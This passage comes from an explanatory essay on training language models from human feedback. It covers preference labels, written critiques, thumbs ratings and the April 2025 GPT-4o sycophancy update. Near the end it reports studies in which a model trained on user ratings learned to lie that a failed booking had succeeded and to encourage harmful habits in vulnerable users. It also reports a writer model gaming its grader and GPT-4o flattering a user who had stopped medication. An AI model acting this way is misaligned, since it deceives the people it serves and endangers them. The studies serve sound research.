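| Praise and a warning | 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 0 |
| Warning only | 5 | 10 | 7 | 40% | −0.27 |

The fitted rewards correspond to a labeller who would choose praise over the warning 63% of the time, but every real labeller would choose praise either always or never. A chatbot trained towards the highest reward would only praise her, even though that is the worst of the three replies on average and worthless to 40% of the labellers. Both groups like one of the other replies, but no labeller ranks it first.

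In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define *hidden context* as anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, a passing mood or the instructions for that batch. They prove that with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each one wins. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off customers. The chatbot learns to leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. This omission slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

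If the labellers had scored the replies out of 10, an ordinary regression would have estimated each reply's average score and favoured the one with both praise and a warning. This relies on one person's 9 meaning the same as another's, which is a strong assumption for any rating scale. Even so, the scores would have provided some evidence of how strongly people felt.

Borda count also gives labellers who know how the system works a reason to misreport their first choice. If the 40% claimed to like the mixed reply better than the plain warning, the mixed reply would win 70% of its comparisons and beat praise, which wins 60%.

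Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on Anthropic data in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the data didn't record which. The ranges showed where the two goals conflicted. Penalising answers with wide ranges made the reward model much less likely to favour the output of *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety training. A wide range is a useful warning that labellers disagreed, but it doesn't show who disagreed or about what.

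### Perfect comparisons can still mislead

The same problem can arise even when all the labellers agree. Suppose 60% of the chatbot's users have spoken to their doctor and 40% haven't. Labellers can tell from the wording who has, but the model can't. The table of values stays the same, except that its two groups are now users instead of labellers, and the model must still give everyone the same reply.

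No training method can reliably make that choice from comparisons, because other values would produce the same labels. Suppose both kinds of user valued the mixed reply at 1, but the first kind valued praise at 10 and the warning at 0, while the second kind valued the warning at 10 and praise at 0. Every comparison would come out as before, but the mixed reply would now be worth 1 on average and praise 6. A method that chooses praise does badly under the original values, and a method that chooses the mixed reply does much worse under the new ones.

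In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove a theorem about what preference labels leave out. They describe a language model as a fixed set of ways of answering, learned from initial training on text, plus a rule that assigns each query to one of them. Later training can change only the rule. They assume that labellers compare every pair of answers to every query and never make a mistake. They measure failure by *distortion*, the average value of the best model that training could have produced divided by the average value of the model it did produce.

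They proved that for any starting model and any training method, there is some set of values for which distortion is at least proportional to the square root of the number of ways of answering. With 100 ways, the best model could be worth roughly ten times as much as the trained one, though the theorem doesn't give the exact multiple. The proof borrows from the theory of elections, with queries as voters, ways of answering as candidates, and groups of queries that a model treats alike as electoral districts. As with the rest of the problem of unidentifiable causes, more labels can't repair this loss.

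How much this matters for real models depends on the assumptions:

- **The model can't recognise every query.** A model that could would simply use the winning answer for each one, and perfect comparisons would be enough. Zhao and colleagues argue that real models can't always judge in advance whether, say, a problem needs careful checking. This seems right, though more capable models should suffer less from it.
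- **Training only redirects existing abilities.** The researchers cite evidence for this, including that reasoning habits already appear in models before such training, but they acknowledge that the question is still in dispute. The theorem doesn't cover training that teaches new abilities.
- **The values are the worst possible.** The theorem says that bad cases exist, not that they are common. RLHF has worked well for teaching models to follow instructions, so many practical cases must be milder.
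- **Labellers make no errors.** Oddly, errors could help. If people choose the worse answer more often when two answers are close in value, the error rate reveals the size of the gap.

The last point is the best argument against the theorem's practical importance, because the Bradley-Terry formula assumes it. If the scores in the formula are people's true values, enough labels will recover the differences between them. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify that errors follow this pattern, and that a small change to it brings the problem back. Suppose the chance of choosing A is A's value divided by the total value of A and B. Two answers worth 0.01 and 0.03 then produce the same labels as two worth 0.25 and 0.75, so nobody can tell from the labels which query matters more. Zhao and colleagues proved that with errors of this kind, distortion can grow in proportion to the number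 of ways of answering, rather than just to its square root.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the problem in practice. Reasoning models often *backtrack*, abandoning one line of thought to try another. Most of the backtracking they examined in the model DeepSeek R1 was unnecessary, but the habit protects against the mistakes that do occur. Backtracking is therefore a compromise, like the reply with both praise and a warning. For each of 50 questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs.

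This supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how much preference labels harm a model's reasoning. To show any harm, the researchers would have had to train a model on those labels. The judge was also a model, and it is reasonable to prefer the shorter of two correct answers.

The theorem also stops applying once labellers supply a little cardinal feedback. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a fixed limit, and the number of scores it requests grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. They suggest that labellers could flag especially poor answers or mark how large a preference is. In the epilepsy example, a "dangerous" flag on the praise-only reply would be about as coarse as feedback gets, but it would reveal what no number of comparisons could.

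### When the formula loses more than the label

Sometimes the comparisons contain the needed information and Bradley-Terry training discards it. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) demonstrates this with a *world model*, which predicts what will follow from an action. The model, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, read a description of a robot arm pushing a small cube past an obstacle and gave a probability for each of 12 outcomes. The correct probabilities came from simulating each push 80 times with different friction, delay and positioning error. Before any feedback, the model's estimates of the chance of an accident were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on layouts it hadn't seen.

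In one experiment, a model that predicted the outcomes of simulated pushes was trained further on comparisons from a judge who never lied. For each comparison, the simulator produced an outcome, and the judge picked whichever of two candidate descriptions was closer to it. Bradley-Terry training, which treated the model's own probabilities as the strengths of the two candidates, moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that hadn't occurred in any of the 80 simulations of the same push. Those outcomes had 0.8 points before the feedback.

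An outcome can win comparisons even if it never happens. Suppose a cube stops on the target, and a judge must choose between the candidates "elsewhere on the table" and "fell off the table". The judge picks the first because it is closer to what happened, and the formula raises its probability even if the cube never stops elsewhere on the table.

More data didn't help. The misplaced probability was 33 points with 16 comparisons per push and between 38 and 43 points with 64 or more. Before training, Shi and colleagues had calculated that the formula's ideal solution would misplace 37.9 points, so the model was learning that solution.

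Three alternatives kept the misplaced probability at or below 1.4 points:

- The researchers trained on the same comparisons with a formula that included the judge's rule, and so asked how likely each verdict would be if the model's probabilities were correct.
- They trained on the outcomes themselves, which requires the data that comparisons were supposed to replace.
- As a control, they trained on feedback generated from the model's own predictions, to check that further training alone didn't cause the shift.

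The first alternative used the same labels, so the fault lay in the formula. This alternative is hard to replicate with human labellers, though, because nobody can write down the rule a person follows when choosing between two answers.

The distortion made decisions worse, but not always by much. With the safety threshold chosen before the feedback, the robot wrongly refused to push in about 13% of conditions, up from 1.7%. Resetting the threshold with true outcome data fixed this. When the researchers removed four physically impossible outcomes from the list, about 29 points of probability were still misplaced, but the average loss in decision quality fell below one point.

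Shi and colleagues' result is a warning about using preference-trained models as forecasters, since an outcome that wins comparisons doesn't necessarily happen often. They tested one small model on one simulated task, so the result doesn't imply that chatbots have the same 40% error. A chatbot's reward scores also aren't meant to be the frequencies of events.

### Asking for the reason

Developers can ask labellers why they chose an answer. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had labellers choose between two mushrooms that differed in up to six features, such as colour, smell and weight. The labellers also said which mushroom was better on each feature and which features had mattered to their choice. If a labeller mentioned only colour and smell, the method assumed that the other four were irrelevant. It then created new comparisons by swapping those four features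 between the mushrooms and keeping the labeller's choice, so one answer produced many training examples.

In simulations, the method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference labels to train an accurate reward model, and its advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered. It also beat plain comparisons on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 turned people's written descriptions into lists of relevant features.

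A study with 36 people gave similar results. Participants who compared features and also described what mattered didn't report significantly more difficulty or frustration than those who only picked a mushroom. Participants who compared features without describing anything found the task harder and took longer. An extra task is unlikely to make the work easier, and with 12 people in each group this result may be chance. The researchers also assigned participants their preferences, so the study doesn't show how well people can explain their own.

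Mushrooms suit this method because their features are few, known in advance and easy to swap. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping is harder in text. Nobody can swap the tone of two medical answers and be sure that nothing else has changed. Training directly on written criticism doesn't require a list of features, but it does require interpreting the writing.

### Recovering reasons afterwards

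Developers hold millions of labels without explanations, so several groups have tried to infer the reasons from the choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven public datasets. For each pair of answers, they converted both into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. A small neural network then learned to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which applied to any one pair. A language model read examples of each feature and named it, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length was held constant.

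These few features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, some labellers had written down their reasons, which the method did not use. A language model judged that 60.4% of those reasons matched at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The labels therefore contain some information about people's reasons, though the standard for a match was loose.

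The recovered features can expose problems in the labels. On LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the winning answers were unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of the labels where this feature was strongest. Training the reward model on the changed labels raised its accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, without measurably harming its other abilities.

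A feature can predict labellers' choices without being a reason for them. In another dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the person had asked. Without reading the examples, a developer might conclude that the labellers didn't care about the environment, even though three-quarters of the group described themselves as politically centre or left. A reward model trained on these labels could mark down sustainability even where it is relevant.

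*Inverse Constitutional AI* searches for a short list of written principles from which a language model can reconstruct the preference labels. But reconstructing a label shows only that a principle is consistent with the choice.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, July 2026) lets people check the inferred reasons. A language model suggests reasons for choosing each option in a set of decisions and condenses them into a few named dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas or "emotional depth" for films. The preference model then uses only those dimensions. The researchers tested it on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, with 20 choices per person. It predicted unseen choices better than a model restricted to the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

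The names may not explain this gain. For films, a standard statistical method that finds the main directions of variation without naming them predicted choices about equally well. Names do let people correct the model. When participants could keep or delete each inferred reason, accuracy on dilemmas rose by a further 4.5 points, but accuracy on films didn't improve. Film participants still clearly preferred the summaries of their tastes that included their edits, so people's approval of an explanation is weak evidence that it is correct.

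Chatbot answers look harder to describe than films. Fifteen named dimensions accounted for only 6% of the variation between chatbot answers, compared with about 15% for ten dimensions of films. The researchers didn't test the chatbot dimensions on people.

All of these methods find patterns across many choices, which is often what a developer needs. They can't establish why a labeller made a particular choice, or separate two features that always appear together. If every answer that mentioned a doctor was also better written, no analysis of the labels would show whether people wanted the mention of a doctor or the better writing. The labels also contain no information about a feature that never differed between the two answers. Movva and colleagues suggest checking for such features before paying labellers, since this requires only the answers.

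Facts from outside the conversation, such as the woman's seizure, also can't be recovered. Neither can information about who judged if the developer doesn't store it, but storing it takes little effort. One of the seven datasets included an anonymous ID for each labeller, which Movva and colleagues used to estimate that 18% of labellers preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although the dataset as a whole strongly favoured lists.

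## Experiments that train models on written feedback

When a label leaves out the reason for a choice, a developer can ask for the reason in writing. But training needs a number to increase or an example to imitate, and a paragraph of criticism is neither. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, got round this by having a language model act on the criticism and then training on the result. Hired annotators read machine-written summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts and described the most important shortcoming of each one in their own words. The training had three steps:

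1. A language model read the post, the summary and the criticism, and wrote five revised summaries.
2. The same model picked the revision that dealt best with the criticism.
3. The researchers trained GPT-3 to write the chosen revision when it saw only the post.

The summaries kept improving as Scheurer and colleagues added criticism, up to the full 5,000 examples. They also used a reward model trained on comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on criticism. Evaluators preferred these summaries to human-written ones 50.8% of the time, a higher rate than either kind of feedback achieved alone.

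The method needs a model that can follow criticism, and in 2023 few could. When the researchers asked models to delete particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and a version with 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.2% of the time. Models were also weak at the second step, picking the best of several revisions. Evaluators preferred the model's pick to a random revision 56% of the time, but preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time.

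### How much of the critique survives

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods of this kind and orders them by how much they compress the critique. Preference labels compress it most, to a single verdict on a pair of answers. Process supervision gives each step of an answer its own score. Self-improvement methods use feedback to decide which of a model's answers to train on, then discard the feedback. The least compressed methods give the model the whole critique during training.

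In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model on written feedback without turning it into scores. The model learns which answers go with which feedback, much as an image generator learns which pictures go with which captions. A developer can then ask for the kind of answer that earns good feedback.

Tayal and colleagues also put Scheurer's method in the least compressed group, but it doesn't fit well there, as they partly acknowledge. GPT-3 never saw the criticism during training, so anything in the criticism that didn't change the revision was lost.

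The survey also points out that there is no general guarantee of when written feedback makes learning faster, although Xu and colleagues' theory gives one for an idealised learner, so for now the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Two ways to learn from a critic

The most detailed comparison so far is in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, read the learner's answers and wrote critiques of up to 200 words. The researchers wanted the learner to do well on its first attempt, without a critique.

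An obvious approach is to let the model read the critique, try again, and earn a reward for each attempt. This mostly taught the model to use critiques. On a task of finding routes through a grid, the trained model reached 83.6% accuracy after a critique but only 38.4% on its first attempt.

In *self-distillation*, the learner's revised answers become training examples for its first attempts:

1. The learner answers the same question eight times, and a program marks each answer 1 or 0.
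2. The critic writes a critique of each answer that needs one.
3. The learner reads the question, its own answer and the critique, and writes a fresh answer that doesn't mention the critique. The program marks that too.
4. Training makes the fresh answer more or less likely *as a reply to the question alone*, in proportion to a weight.

The weight is

weight = mark of the revised answer − average mark of the first attempts

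Suppose two of the eight first attempts are right, so their average score is 0.25. Measured against that average, a correct revision gets a weight of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Reinforcement learning would normally compare each revision with the other revisions. With that method, if the critiques were so good that all eight revisions were right, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

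*Feedback modelling* trains the learner to predict the critique. The learner sees a question and its own answer, and training reduces

−log P(critique | question, answer)

alongside the usual training on marks. To predict that a critic will object to an unproved assumption, a model has to represent the assumption as a flaw, and the same parameters also produce its answers. This gives the learner something to learn from even when every attempt fails. Song and colleagues proved, for a simplified model early in training, that rare successes leave parts of the model's internal representation almost unchanged and that predicting critiques changes them. They didn't prove that the change improves the answers.

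### Large gains on puzzles, small ones on mathematics

The table shows accuracy on the first attempt, with no critique available. In "Marks, two attempts", the obvious approach described above, the learner reads critiques but training uses only the marks.

| Task | Before training | Marks, one attempt | Marks, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
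| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

In Knights and Knaves, the learner must work out which of five islanders always lie. Written feedback more than doubled the learner's accuracy on this task and on Shortest Path. When the practice problems came from the DAPO collection, the two methods scored 2.2 and 4.1 points higher than one-attempt training on marks on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The gain on AIME is about one more problem solved out of 30.

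The puzzles suit written feedback partly because one program generated both the practice and test puzzles, so advice about one puzzle carried over to the next. Advice about a particular mathematics problem is harder to reuse. Before any training, a critique raised the learner's accuracy on MATH500 from 37.6% to 58.3% on the problems it discussed, but training turned only a fraction of that gain into better first attempts on new problems.

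The task in Binary Matrix is to find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero. Training on marks over two attempts already reached 95.0%, which left little room for improvement, and the two text methods added less than 3 points, or about five of the 200 test puzzles. It is unclear why marks did so well here. The learner had critiques to read, but before training they hadn't helped it at all on this task.

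Song and colleagues also tested story writing, with a model giving the marks. On the LitBench set, training on marks for one attempt scored 6.83 out of 10, feedback modelling 8.40 and self-distillation 8.80. Another method, which used critiques only to rewrite the learner's prompt without training the learner, scored 8.25. Text therefore helped a great deal on this task, but most of the benefit didn't require training. On the puzzles, rewriting the prompt achieved almost nothing.

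### More words, or a better-informed critic?

To test whether the wording of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a single sentence saying whether the learner's previous answer was correct. The learner still got a second attempt, but the sentence contained only the one bit of information already in the mark. Self-distillation did clearly worse with this sentence than with full critiques, both on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics. When the researchers trained on marks over two attempts, the critiques made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves, because nothing in that method trains the learner to use their content in its first answer.

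So the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic had 29 times as many parameters as the learner, and some critiques contained the answer. In one Shortest Path example, the learner answered that the puzzle was infeasible, and the critique listed every square on a valid route. In a mathematics example, the critique gave the correct total for a sum the learner had got wrong. Weaker models are already known to improve by copying a stronger model's solutions, and improvement of that kind doesn't show much about feedback.

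Other critiques were closer to what a teacher might write. One said that the learner had assumed without proof that an islander was truthful, and suggested testing each assumption for contradictions. The learner's revision named all five islanders correctly, although it never derived the answer in its written reasoning.

The comparison doesn't include a learner trained on the critic's own worked solutions, so it doesn't show how much the critiques added beyond plain imitation. A cleaner test would keep the same critic and vary only how much information its feedback can carry, or have the model criticise itself.

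### 3.3 bits against 17,600

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *LLM-as-a-Coach*. They trained models on 7,500 requests from real chatbot users, such as one for a chapter of a Morocco guidebook. For each request, GPT-4o first wrote a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a judge model reads the answer and the rubric and returns a score from 1 to 10. In their method, the same model acts as a coach and writes general advice. For a draft that kept calling Morocco "amazing", the coach recommended concrete sensory details.

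A frozen copy of the learner then reads the advice along with the request. Training moves the learner's next-word probabilities towards the copy's at each word of the learner's own answer. This is self-distillation again, but it needs no marks or second answer.

A score out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits. The written advice can run to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 150,000 and can carry about 17.2 bits, so the advice can carry at most roughly 17,600 bits. Ye and colleagues warn that this is only the capacity of the channel, and that the usable information could be far smaller.

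The results differ much less than the ceilings do. WildChat scores are out of 100 on requests held back from training, and AlpacaEval scores are the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Learner | Source of feedback | WildChat, scores | WildChat, advice | AlpacaEval, scores | AlpacaEval, advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself | 79.2 | 80.0 | 37.3% | 40.0% |
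| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 80.4 | 80.7 | 38.2% | 37.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Itself | 76.0 | 77.1 | 45.9% | 50.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B | GPT-4o | 76.8 | 78.2 | 44.7% | 48.5% |

Across these and three other benchmarks, advice won 18 of 20 comparisons, tied one and lost one. The loss was on AlpacaEval, where Qwen3-8B did better with GPT-4o's scores than with its advice. Advice can carry more than 5,000 times as much information as a score, but on WildChat it added between 0.3 and 1.4 points. Training on scores also had little effect. When OLMo-3-7B judged itself, scores raised its performance by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.4 for advice.

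Advice also beat scores when the model coached itself, so its advantage doesn't depend on a stronger coach. That isn't quite the same as learning without outside knowledge, because GPT-4o had written the rubrics. An experiment with two smaller models, a learner with 1.7 billion parameters and a coach with 4 billion, shows how much this matters. The researchers varied what the frozen copy read:

| Feedback | WildChat score | Accuracy on separate instructions |
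| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 64.8 | 68.0% |
| Score from 1 to 10, ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.7 | 67.6% |
| One of ten fixed instructions | 66.3 | 68.5% |
| The rubric, with no comment on the answer | 68.1 | 65.6% |
| The coach's whole critique | 67.9 | 64.6% |
| General advice | 68.6 | 68.8% |

Of these experiments, the one in the third row is most like a feedback menu. The coach could see the same information as before but had to pick one of ten instructions, such as "Improve factual accuracy". These instructions produced 39% of the improvement that free advice did, while a score produced 76%. A menu of ten options and a score out of ten can each carry at most 3.3 bits, so capacity can't explain the difference. A menu designed around the learner's faults might have done better.

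The fourth row counts against the idea that rich feedback drives the improvement. Reading the rubric alone, with no feedback on the answer, produced 87% of the improvement from advice. Most of what the learner needed was a description of a good answer, which GPT-4o had already written in the rubric. The whole critique did slightly worse than the rubric and made the learner worse at following unrelated instructions. Ye and colleagues think the copy started to write like a critic and the learner imitated it.

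The gaps in this table are small and come from one pair of models. The scores in both tables are averages over each method's three best checkpoints, which inflates the results for every method. GPT-4o judged all the benchmarks, though the researchers found the same trends with a stronger judge.

### Written feedback for the reward model

Developers can also keep the reward model and train it on written feedback. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used one copy of Qwen3-8B to write short stories and another to grade them. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert, writing a detailed assessment of each story followed by a score.

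With a grader trained on the full assessments, the writer reached the same quality as when the expert graded every story. A second grader was trained on the same amount of data, but only on the scores. Within 200 training steps each time, the writer learned to raise this grader's scores in ways that lowered the expert's. Updating the grader with new scores fixed the problem only briefly.

In another version, Ye and Benton removed the scores and kept the written assessments. With a smaller budget of examples, that grader recovered about 80% of the possible improvement, the same as a grader that had both scores and assessments.

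This is good evidence that scores discard information a grader can use. However, the grader trained on text wrote out its reasoning before scoring, while the other produced a number directly, so some of the difference may come from that reasoning. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice.

### Feedback that people wrote

Critiques from models don't show what ordinary users would write. Song and colleagues instructed their critic to work through each solution step by step and give concrete hints. An annoyed user may type "this is wrong", which is no more informative than the one-sentence feedback that did badly in their test. They acknowledge that real feedback may be noisy or subjective and would probably need filtering.

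Critiques by paid annotators are a step closer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 12,000 of them, along with 48,000 preference labels that had no explanation. They were training a reward model that writes a critique of two answers before choosing one. If training rewards only the choice, a bad critique earns full credit about half the time by luck. So they had another model, Qwen3.7-Max, turn each human critique into a list of key points, and used these lists to train a checker. The checker draws up key points for any pair of answers, and counts how many the reward model's critique gets right (m), leaves out (u) or gets wrong (e):

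quality = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model receives this score as a bonus only if it also chose the right answer. If all its attempts choose the wrong answer, it is given the points that one of them missed and tries again.

On all seven benchmarks, the resulting reward models outscored those trained only on preference labels. They also beat an earlier method that reduced each human critique to one number. The checker learned from 12,000 explained choices how to assess critiques for the other 48,000, which suggests that developers don't need an explanation for every label. But Qwen3.7-Max helped to interpret the human critiques, so some of the improvement may come from that model rather than from the critiques.

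Real users write feedback without anyone asking them to, in their next message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained on about 50,000 such messages from 14,000 public chatbot conversations. For each word of the chatbot's answer, they calculated

log P(word | conversation, next message) − log P(word | conversation)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the word after "yes" had a probability of 0.8 before the model read the complaint and 0.1 afterwards, the natural log of the ratio is −2.1, and training makes that word less likely. If the user's next message is about something else, the two probabilities are almost equal, so training changes little.

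Training on conversations that contained users' written feedback improved Qwen3-8B on all five of the main benchmarks, raising its AlpacaEval score from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on mathematics and coding. The conversations were about 3% of the original collection, selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for corrections. When Qwen3-8B was trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations, it gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, and its mathematics and coding score dropped slightly. The experiment shows that models can learn from users' own words, but not how much information a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would have lost, because it had no ratings from the same users for comparison.

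A model that learns from text can also learn the wrong lesson in more detail. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained to act on critiques may follow them indiscriminately, even when they are wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell harmless feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. Users can also do this unintentionally. The woman who stopped her epilepsy tablets might well have thanked the chatbot for its praise, and training on her thanks could have made such praise more likely.

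## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in deployed chatbots

Users who don't type a reaction into the conversation can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. This records approval or disapproval of that answer, usually with the conversation attached. Unlike a preference label, it doesn't compare the answer with an alternative. If the woman pressed thumbs-up for the chatbot's praise, the developer couldn't tell whether she would have liked a more cautious reply just as much.

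The main chatbots also let users explain a rating. Gemini users who click "Good response" or "Bad response" can select a reason, write a comment and attach the files they had uploaded, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. People with school accounts, and some with work accounts, can't add comments or files. In Claude, a thumbs-down opens a form with a menu of issue types and a box for details, as Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai* shows.

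*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how OpenAI came to ask ChatGPT users for less written feedback. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, it ran a contest for free-form reports of risks and harms, and winners received $500 in credits. In May 2023, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down opened a text box. By May 2024, pressing thumbs-down opened a list of categories instead.

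### Who presses the buttons

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point, 63% had rated an answer after regenerating it, and 29% had written a comment. Daily users were more likely to have given a thumbs rating, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment. Users could describe harm in the comment box, but social or ethical concerns were the least common reason for using it. Most people who wrote comments wanted to improve the system's performance.

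These percentages are almost certainly too high for users in general, because the researchers recruited many respondents through a screening survey that asked about feedback. Among the 78 respondents who had used none of the three methods, the most common reason was not knowing the option existed.

The number of ChatGPT users who rate answers isn't freely available, as Cooper and Zafiroglu note, but most conversations probably end without a rating. Users who are satisfied already have what they came for, and the rest will usually get a better answer sooner by rephrasing their request. Written feedback is uncommon too. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that about 82% expressed no feedback, 17% were negative, and about 1% were positive.

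A low response rate distorts ratings less than a difference in response rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied, 1% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up, and 10% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. The developer receives 9 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 47%. If an update then makes satisfied users twice as likely to press the button, approval rises to 64%, although no more users are satisfied. Collecting ratings from more users would make the approval rate more precise but would not correct this bias.

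### What a press can mean

The person who rates an answer is usually the person who asked the question. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects this leads to *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Someone who asks whether her plan is sound already has an opinion of it, so her rating partly measures whether the chatbot agreed with her.

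Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of correct answers that contradict them and 80% of wrong answers that agree with them. A model trained on these ratings would get more reward for agreeing with a user's mistake than for correcting it, even if users prefer correct answers when everything else is equal.

Lambert thinks people press thumbs-down out of frustration, and he has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that users often rate an answer before its consequences appear, and can't see everything the chatbot did. Some users may also reward harmful answers on purpose.

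Researchers had found problems with training on users' reactions well before the best-known case. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used signals that require no button, such as whether the user replied and how long the conversation lasted. Annotators preferred answers based on one measure of length to the baseline by 12 percentage points, but length signals also tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. A signal that combined length with expressions of joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

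Williams and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

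In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users were set up to reward the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with those users.

The researchers designed the simulated users to give these ratings, and gave the model background descriptions that hinted at which users were gullible. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people give them.

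### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal during reinforcement learning. The update combined this change with several others, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

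Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new model to a small number of users and tracking their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided the positive results outweighed this and completed the launch on 25 April.

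The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether its answers are better or just more flattering.

The new model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

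OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and committed to letting qualitative signals block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. By July 2025, according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI hadn't published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

### Did words beat numbers?

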